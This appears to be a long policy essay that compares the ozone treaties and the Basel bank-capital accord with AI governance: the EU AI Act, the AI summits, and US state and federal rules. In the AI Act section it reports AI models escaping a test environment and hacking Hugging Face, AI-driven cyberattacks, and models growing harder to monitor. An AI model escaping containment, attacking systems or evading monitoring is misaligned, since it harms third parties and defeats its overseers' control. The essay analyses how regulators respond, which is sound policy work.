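In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty without binding limits. Its members promise to cooperate on research, exchange data and meet regularly, and they can then negotiate separate treaties, called protocols, that set binding limits. A state can join the framework with little commitment, before anybody knows what the limits should be. Even so, governments were slow to join. The U.S. Department of Commerce briefing *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) counted 28 signatures by December 1986 but only six to eight ratifications, and questioned whether a protocol could take effect in time for the EPA's timetable.

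The talks on a protocol took nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. The worst obstacle may have been a group of officials in Washington, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, who reopened the scientific questions and opposed the deeper cuts. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then calculated that a freeze and a first 20% cut would bring benefits about 100 times their cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA in June 1987.

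According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the Montreal Protocol froze CFC production at 1986 levels and cut consumption by 20% by mid-1994 and by another 30% by mid-1999. The treaty was also a conditional commitment, binding no country until enough had ratified it. The Los Angeles Times' *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (1987) criticised the Reagan administration for reopening the threshold days before the signing. A draft had let countries with 40% of world production block the treaty from taking effect. The final text required eleven ratifications from countries with two-thirds of world consumption, and the Protocol came into force in January 1989.

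The treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the ban if it met the same limits and reported its data. Without these measures, a country outside the treaty could have taken over the production that members gave up, just as European companies had gained from the American aerosol ban. In the payoff table, the import ban lowers the 4 points that a state gets for racing while others restrain themselves. The penalty also grows with membership, since every country that joins closes another market to those outside. Some designs for an AI treaty also restrict trade with non-members.

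Members can tighten the Protocol in two ways. They can make earlier or deeper cuts to chemicals already on its list through an "adjustment". They seek consensus, but under the 1987 text a two-thirds majority could decide if it accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The adjustment then bound every member after six months, including those that had voted against it. Members can also add a chemical through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This division is sensible because a government accepts in advance that a number may change, but not that others may regulate a different industry without its consent.

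In London in 1990 the Protocol's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop by the end of 1995 whatever the others did. In Copenhagen in November 1992 the members agreed on a faster phase-out, which the EPA then wrote into American rules. National and international steps had begun to alternate, and each took months. In 2016 an amendment extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

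Domestic law limits this flexibility. An American appeals court held in 2006 that certain decisions by the Protocol's members were not "law" that the EPA had to follow, and it suggested that treating them as law would raise constitutional problems. If an AI treaty relied on its members to tighten it by vote, each member would first need to settle in its own law what such a vote could bind it to do.

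### Bank capital and the Act of 1983

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. Suppose two banks each have $10 million of capital and each earn 0.5% a year on their loans. Regulators require the first to hold capital worth 8% of its loans, so it can lend $125 million and earn $625,000. The second needs only 4%, so it can lend $250 million and earn twice as much. It could charge borrowers a quarter of a percentage point less than the first bank and still match its profit, but a loss of 4% on its loans would wipe out its capital.

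In the 1980s Japanese banks were in the position of the second bank. American banks had lent heavily abroad. Their claims on foreigners grew from $42 billion in 1970 to $409 billion in September 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). When Latin American borrowers ran into difficulties in 1982, those loans threatened the banks' solvency. In 1983 Congress was considering a larger American contribution to the International Monetary Fund, and it wanted tighter control of the banks in return.

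The International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 addressed both problems. As codified in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), it requires federal agencies to set minimum levels of capital and lets them issue enforceable orders to a bank that falls short. It also requires the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. The statute does not make higher American requirements conditional on an international agreement, so American regulators could have gone ahead alone. The Cato Institute's *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, however, describes the higher requirements as dependent on such an agreement.

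In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked other central bank governors to accept a minimum capital-to-assets ratio of 5%, and they refused. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from about a dozen rich countries, kept comparing national definitions of capital without agreeing on a minimum. In January 1986 the American agencies proposed new capital rules for their own banks. The banks protested that their foreign rivals would face nothing similar, and the regulators concluded that they needed foreign partners (Tamura 2005, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*).

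### A standard for two countries

The Federal Reserve turned to the Bank of England, which was reorganising its own supervision, disliked the standard then emerging in the European Community and also had Japanese banks competing in its home market. Officials began negotiating in autumn 1986, and on 8 January 1987 they published a common measure of capital and a plan for a common minimum. The notice in the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

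The measure gives each asset a weight according to the borrower. The version that the Basel Committee eventually adopted required a bank to have capital worth at least 8% of its weighted assets, at least half of it in shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. For example, a bank might have $100 million of ordinary company loans, which count in full, and $100 million of its own government's bonds, which count as zero. Its weighted assets would be $100 million, so it would need $8 million of capital.

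Japanese bankers took the notice as a threat of exclusion from New York and London, the two most important cities for an international bank, although it did not threaten to close any market. Exclusion would have been disastrous for Japanese banks, which did over a third of the world's international lending. The bankers complained that the proposal was an attempt to slow them down, and then concentrated on getting better terms.

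Japanese banks owned large stakes in other companies, which had risen far above the price the banks paid, and their main demand was to count 70% of these paper gains as capital. American and British regulators objected that share prices were too volatile. At a Basel meeting in April 1987, Japan was isolated. In June the Ministry of Finance showed an American delegation that the proposed formula would make major Japanese banks look much weaker than American ones, although the credit rating agency Moody's gave nine of the Japanese banks its top rating and had downgraded several big American banks. The Americans made concessions, and in September the three governments settled on 45%, roughly the portion of the gain a bank would keep after tax if it sold the shares.

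The Basel Committee's other members then faced an agreement among the countries with the most important banking markets. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* describes it as a fait accompli that greatly sped up their talks. The full Committee agreed in December 1987, eleven months after the Anglo-American announcement, and central bank governors adopted the Basel Accord in 1988.

### Shared solution or American imposition?

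The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave the first influential account of the Accord. He argued that regulators everywhere wanted safer banks, but none could demand more capital without making its own banks less competitive. On his reading, American and British leadership resolved this dilemma, and all the countries gained.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, disagree. They argue that American politicians wanted an agreement to satisfy both domestic voters, who wanted tougher rules, and domestic banks, which wanted protection from the cost, and that the Accord shifted some of this cost onto foreign banks. Agreement came only after the United States used its financial power to remove the status quo as an option.

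Tamura offers Japan as a counterexample. The Ministry of Finance had been trying, without much success, to make Japanese banks hold more capital, and it used the foreign pressure to push them. It warned the banks that the terms might be severe and selectively leaked details of the talks to encourage them to raise money early. Putnam had described much the same pattern in the negotiations at the Bonn summit. The banks were also broadly satisfied with the 45% concession, which counts against the view that the Accord was simply imposed on Japan. Some observers expected the Accord to make the banks more competitive.

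Oatley and Nabors are partly right, however, because Japanese bankers did not believe they could refuse. Japan negotiated because of the threat, and it got decent terms because of its own large share of world lending.

The concession did not help Japan in the end, because share prices collapsed after 1989 and erased the paper gains. A 1991 estimate by Salomon Brothers, which Tamura reproduces, put the average ratio of the big city banks at 8.1% with the Nikkei share index at 22,500, but at 7.4%, below the minimum, with the index at 18,500. Tamura also finds that Japan's application of the Accord fell short of its spirit throughout the 1990s, because politicians and regulators were reluctant to make weak banks admit their losses. Although the Accord set a common minimum ratio, domestic supervisors still had to decide how honestly banks calculated theirs.

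### The conditions, and whether frontier AI meets them

In both cases the first national rule had little influence abroad. Foreign production grew for years after the aerosol ban, and Volcker failed to win international agreement in 1984 even though the new Act had already passed. National rules led to agreement only when other conditions were present.

**Market power** put pressure on outsiders in both cases. The United States made only about 30% of the world's CFCs in 1985, so the pressure came largely from the Protocol's import bans. In banking, control over access to New York and London was enough. American AI rules could work in the same way on a developer in a small country that needs American customers, and the EU has tried to use its own market to lead by law. Chinese developers are harder to pressure because they can train models at home and sell them to a huge home market, whereas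 a Japanese bank could not do international business properly without New York. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so excluding Chinese developers would have to hurt them quickly to matter.

Compliance was also easy to measure. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could count the tonnes. The AI agreement that Finke assumes caps the computing power used to train a model, which can also be measured. But as methods improve, developers can train more capable models under the same cap, which makes AI more like banking than ozone. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, but how much protection an 8% capital ratio gave depended on whether the market was rising or falling. States may find it easier to agree on a cap for AI than to keep it matched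 to the danger.

The cost of compliance depends on what the rule requires. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and CFC producers could earn more from the substitutes. Reporting duties and outside audits are also cheap compared with training a frontier model. A limit on capability is different, because a weaker model is no substitute for a stronger one. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would lack the advantages of the ozone case, since its costs would fall on a concentrated group while its benefits would be spread widely. A limit on training would distribute costs and benefits in the same way.

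Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace in a discussion at the World Economic Forum in 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. DuPont, however, had something to sell once the ban took effect. The nearest equivalent among AI companies would be a developer so far ahead in safety techniques that a strict rule would cost it less than it cost its rivals, or even let it sell them the means to comply.

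The threat to act alone put pressure on different groups in the two cases. With CFCs, it frightened American companies, which then wanted their competitors bound as well. The threat was credible because a statute imposed a duty, the EPA had put the danger on record and a plaintiff was ready to return to court. The White House Accord has no such backing. With banks, the threat worked because foreigners feared losing access to a market. Beijing would not be frightened by a threat from Washington to restrain American laboratories, but a threat to keep untested foreign models out of the American market would at least place the burden on foreign developers. This is another reason to start with testing and reporting standards.

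Speed is a further difficulty. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI, and so proposes reversing the Vienna design. Restrictions would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years, with a possible two-year extension, to propose conditions for relaxing them. This would avoid spending the first years on research while the danger grew. But governments could sign the Vienna Convention early because it required almost nothing of them, and a treaty that begins with restrictions would lack that advantage.

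## The EU's AI Act and the AI summits: two orders tried from 2021 to 2026

Governments have tried both orders with AI, national rules first and international agreement first. The European Union passed a law in the hope that foreign companies and parliaments would follow it. Through a series of summits, a Council of Europe treaty and two new United Nations bodies, governments started with texts that many of them could accept and left the laws for later. Neither approach has put a binding limit on how capable a model may become, but the EU law now lets officials in Brussels demand documents from OpenAI, a power that no summit has given anyone.

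### A product-safety law that took in frontier models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft followed the approach of European product-safety law. It banned a few uses of AI, imposed heavy duties on providers of systems for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and left most other uses unregulated. Because a provider's duties depended on its system's intended use, a model with many different uses did not clearly fit any category.

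Legislators added duties for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, and negotiators did not reach a deal until that December. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht uses this episode to warn anyone drafting a treaty. He argues that the Act almost failed because officials had struck their compromises when AI was a minor consumer-market issue, and ministers had little reason to respect those compromises once they saw AI as economic policy with a security side.

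The duties for general-purpose models depend on how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

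A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model learns from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model falls under the basic duties only. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so that model falls under both sets of duties.

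Like any limit on computing power, the threshold becomes less strict in effect as training methods improve. The drafters anticipated this and let the Commission change the number without a new statute, much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

The Act states its duties in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signing is optional for providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents them, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those that don't sign must comply with the substance of the code's three chapters in some other way. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for another year the Commission could not investigate a provider, order it to change anything or fine it (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous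 AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, have slipped further. In July 2026, days before they were due to apply in August, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same law added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

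Part of the trouble was that the member states weren't ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which national office would act as the single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late, took effect before the high-risk rules they had started with. It helped that a single office in Brussels enforces the general-purpose rules, while the high-risk rules depend on 27 national administrations.

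### The AI Office's first cases

On 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing the AI Act, the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) calls this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

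On paper, this is full domestic accountability, because the provider answers to a public authority under a standard set by a legislature and faces a heavy sanction. But the office is small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

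In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story according to which OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post. The timing matters for coordination because a government that first hears of an incident from a public blog post cannot give other governments advance warning.

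The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, and put additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk. According to Euractiv, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

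It is unsettled whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That made sense for a product-safety law, since a household appliance being tested endangers nobody outside the laboratory. But a frontier model with an internet connection can do damage before it is sold, and if the exemption holds, the EU's powers would be weakest at that stage.

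The other gap is verification, because the AI Office receives providers' accounts of their own work but can check few of them. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

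### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect", a term that AI World traces to the legal scholar Anu Bradford in 2012, is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty. It depends on the appeal of a market of some 450 million consumers. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is simpler to run than two, which is why websites around the world ask visitors about cookies. In the de jure form, foreign governments copy the law. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung judged both forms likely for the AI Act, according to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), while Brookings expected only a limited effect.

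Supporters can now cite a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 2,973 companies, but only about 96 of them, or 3%, mention the AI Act in their disclosures and have their headquarters outside the EU. In the survey, 13% of companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mention the Act, which makes about 205 companies. Of these, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

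Many of the 96 probably also sell in Europe, where the Act binds them whatever their nationality, so their mentions of it may be ordinary compliance. A company can also mention a law in its disclosures without changing a product. The foundation itself describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based", and strongest where companies have a commercial reason to conform.

A de facto effect is more likely with frontier models, because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then sells it everywhere. If European rules lead it to run a better test for biological dangers before release, users outside Europe benefit too. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice to keep their access to the European market. Meta refused to sign the code. Rules about services built on a model spread less easily, because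 a company can offer Europeans a different version. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how some American firms responded to EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, while others went to court.

A company can also keep a model out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively identifies regulation, mostly data protection law, as the main cause in 56 of these 68 cases. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, although its data end before the Act became enforceable. In the first five months of 2026, the companies held back no publicly released model from either market.

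So the fear that the Act would deprive Europe of the newest models has little support yet. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle, since US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models in 2026. This weakens the leverage behind the Brussels effect. In the 1980s, regulators could set terms for Japanese banks because they controlled the access to New York that the banks needed. European companies may need American models about as much as American developers need European customers, and the US government has shown that it can cut off the supply.

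In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give a more general reason to doubt that any one government can set the rules. They model regulation as a game. A government makes a local rule, and companies either comply or move the regulated activity elsewhere. If they move it, the government either tolerates the move or extends its law abroad. Moving is easy for digital products. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and showed the results to Europeans. When other governments join the game, some will offer looser rules to attract companies, and some will refuse to let a foreign government dominate a technology they consider vital. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than a global standard set by the EU or the United States.

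The de jure form has been weaker still. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few copies of the Act abroad. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, and Brazil's bill is also risk-based, but neither copies the European text. Ugo Pagallo, whom CEPA cites, blames the Act's complexity. It combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, so a foreign regulator can't easily adopt one part on its own. Marco Almada and Anca Radu instead blame timing, because the EU moved ahead of the slower talks in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. On that view, the EU's speed lost it the chance to write rules that others had helped to shape.

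Complaints from European industry and unready national authorities explain the Digital Omnibus's delays to the Act better than American pressure does. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on many European manufacturers, employers and banks. It left unchanged the schedule for the rules on general-purpose models, which bear hardest on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect those rules to have been delayed instead. Leicht does think Washington has had some success in obstructing the Act, and The Brussels Times describes how American politicians came to treat Brussels as a hostile regulator of American firms. That pressure could still affect how strictly the AI Office enforces the Act.

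### Agreements that left the laws for later

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. Other agreements grew up around them.

| Agreement | Promise | Who made it | Legally binding? | National law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Study the risks of frontier AI together | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | None required |
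| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own limit | 16 companies | No | EU code and some US state laws now call for similar frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories | Yes, once in force | None new so far |
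| Network of state testing institutes, November 2024 | Share methods and run joint tests | Nine countries and the EU | No | None required |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK | No | None required |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Summarise the science each year; hold a yearly discussion | UN General Assembly | No | None required |
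| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Widen access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | None required |

The governments at Bletchley agreed to very little that would burden them, which is why both Washington and Beijing could sign. They did commission the scientific assessment that became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain set up an institute to test frontier models. In 2024 Britain also promised legislation on the most powerful models, but then postponed it.

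After that the agenda drifted, which Leicht attributes to Britain losing control of the subject as more governments started to care about it, until the French dropped the focus on safety altogether. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to endorse the summit's statement. Britain also declined, saying that the statement was unclear on global governance and didn't cover national security enough. A year later the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, which was acceptable to Washington because it imposed no rules. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, still told the meeting that his government rejected global governance of AI.

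The promise that companies made in Seoul has the clearest path to law of any summit promise. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed that before the Paris summit they would each publish a framework stating which risks they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own level and judged its own models, so nobody was accountable in the sense used here. But lawmakers can more easily require a practice that many companies already follow. The EU's code now calls for providers of the riskiest models to have such a framework and send it to the AI Office, and some American states require large developers to publish one.

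Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The summit spread the practice to companies that had no framework and gave them a deadline. Legislators then specified who should receive the frameworks and added penalties for noncompliance.

The testing institutes have a narrower job. Ten of them, counting the EU's AI Office, formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model, which is groundwork for common standards. Most of the institutes see unreleased models only when a company lets them, but the AI Office has been able to insist on access since August 2026. Leicht doubts that the US government treats the network as a place for meaningful agreements, because it came close to closing its own institute. Since the network formed, the American and British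 institutes have both dropped the word "safety" from their names.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, following a digital compact its members had adopted the year before. The August resolution scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence and doesn't prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

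Earlier agreements give some idea of what happens when nothing binds the signatories. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply it in the period examined, and that the rest faced no consequences. Countries can also sign more easily when the wording allows different interpretations. According to the same paper, every G20 member supports "fairness" in AI, but in the EU this has meant moving to ban facial recognition, while in China it has been compatible with systems that recognise a person's ethnicity.

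### A treaty that only the EU has ratified

Unlike the voluntary texts, the Council of Europe's convention will bind those that ratify it. (The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and not part of the EU.) Roberts and colleagues thought it more promising because ratifying states would have to implement it in domestic law, but they warned that states had historically been slow to ratify the Council's conventions.

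They were right about the delay. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 according to the Council of Europe (2026). Eunews explains that the convention comes into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and that at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

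The convention requires states to apply its obligations to their public authorities, but for private developers they can either apply the obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply them, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private actors by implementing the AI Act.

The EU, the only party to ratify the treaty, already had its law. Under the agreement-first approach, governments were supposed to agree on a common text and then write national rules, but here the rules came first and made the text easy to accept. Putnam's account of ratification would predict this, because a legislature that has already adopted a treaty's requirements has little left to object to. The treaty therefore adds little in the EU, and it has no force anywhere else.

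### Leicht's case against agreements made in advance

Leicht argues that the stalemate follows from American incentives. Most developers of frontier models are American, and the United States also controls much of the supply of chips, so an agreement without it would be pointless. But the United States wants nothing on AI that it would need a treaty to get. American politicians could use federal or state law to change how companies build or release models. They have no national AI standard to export, and they would rather fight foreign regulation of American firms with threats than negotiate over it. Leicht sees little sign that the United States still makes concessions to allies in return for modest contributions to a common project, as it once did in other fields.

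In the payoff table, each state gains from the other's restraint, so each has something to offer the other. In Leicht's account, the United States doesn't value restraint by most other countries, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. If so, there is no dilemma for a better-designed treaty to solve.

The other governments can't make up for this. A Chinese proposal would make any country that joined it suspect in Washington. Inspection would also expose details of the best models, which both great powers guard more and more closely. Smaller powers know less about AI than the governments they hope to constrain, and have nothing to bargain with. Leicht cites the American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and divided EU members between two tiers, yet neither India nor the EU fought it as hard as one would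 expect if they had understood the stakes.

Leicht therefore expects governments to act only after something has gone wrong, through narrow deals that leaders settle in a crisis. One of his precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which followed four years of a ruinous arms race and became possible when Britain could no longer afford to compete. Another is the 2015 agreement to contain Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and had American, Russian and Chinese support. He wants researchers to prepare short proposals that leaders could use at short notice, and to brief possible mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar well in advance.

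This argument is weakest on China, a subject on which Leicht says he is no expert. His claim that Washington wants nothing from abroad is most convincing for countries without frontier laboratories. The United States has an obvious interest in how China handles its most capable models, and by September 2026 it wanted at least to hear about Chinese AI incidents. But the incident channel is the kind of narrow, bilateral and late deal he predicted.

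### The case for linking what exists

Roberts and colleagues wrote before Leicht, in response to calls for an international agency like the IAEA. Much of their diagnosis matches his. States are suspicious of each other because they see AI as a source of advantage, and the existing institutions are slow and overlap. But Roberts and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that AI governance already has what political scientists call a regime complex, a loose set of institutions with no central authority, and that governments would gain more from connecting these institutions than from founding another.

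Connecting the institutions would require them to agree on who covers what, share information and align their targets with common advice from an expert body. Otherwise companies can "forum shop" among four standards organisations for the rules they like best. Roberts and colleagues suggest the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, as a temporary source of the expert advice. The G20 could commission the work, as it did with international tax, so that countries outside the OECD would be more willing to accept it. With several forums, work can continue in one if another stalls.

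Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, but worry less about duplication. They argue that overlapping efforts act as natural experiments, and that if one fails the others survive. They concede that forums including both the United States and China will find only narrow common ground.

Roberts and colleagues find hope in climate policy, where governments stopped relying on one central bargain after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009 and encouraged cities, companies and individual states to act. But they also say this change took decades of failure, which is worrying if time is short. They acknowledge too that a loose system makes it easy to break a promise or leave the work to someone else, and UNESCO's recommendation shows how common that is.

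One of Leicht's own examples supports them, though. The Iran deal was a reaction to a crisis, but its negotiators didn't have to set up an inspectorate during the crisis, because the IAEA already had inspectors, methods and decades of practice. If governments seek an AI agreement after a disaster, Leicht's prepared proposals will need somebody to carry them out, and the testing institutes and the UN panel could play a part similar to the IAEA's, though much weaker.

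According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, European leaders were preparing a renewed push for a global pact by November 2026, after the US midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opening in Congress for such talks, though not a quick one. The EU is trying to widen the American win-set from outside by courting the people who can block a deal. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is raising the subject at the G7, the G20 and the UN. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

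This time the EU has more to offer other governments than a law to copy. If OpenAI and Anthropic fully answer the AI Office's questions, the office will have an account of how often their models escaped and what the companies did about it. It can fine them for false answers. Other governments would want that information even if they never copied the AI Act.

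## The United States in 2025 and 2026: state laws, executive power and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Office has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models. Both companies are American, but no federal statute requires them to answer similar questions at home. Three states have passed their own laws on frontier AI. The Trump administration opposes such laws and, since June 2026, has used a mix of voluntary arrangements and emergency orders. These state and federal measures differ in who has to report, who judges the report and what happens to a company that falls short.

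| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | Who judges, and by what standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers, to the public and the state's emergency office | The state attorney general, largely by the developer's own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers, to the public and an office in the state's financial regulator | State officials, largely by the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
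| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part, to federal agencies | Federal agencies, by an unpublished framework | None |
| Export-control directive of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, to the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, largely at its own discretion | Fines and prison under export law |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Company teams and outside auditors, to the company's own board | The auditors and the board, by the company's own standards | None |

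### California, New York and the missing incidents

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

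SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model with 400 billion parameters in the earlier example would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty applies to models before they go on sale,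 when the EU's powers may be weakest.

A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for any of this. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risk, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises or for making false statements about the danger. So a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. It can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

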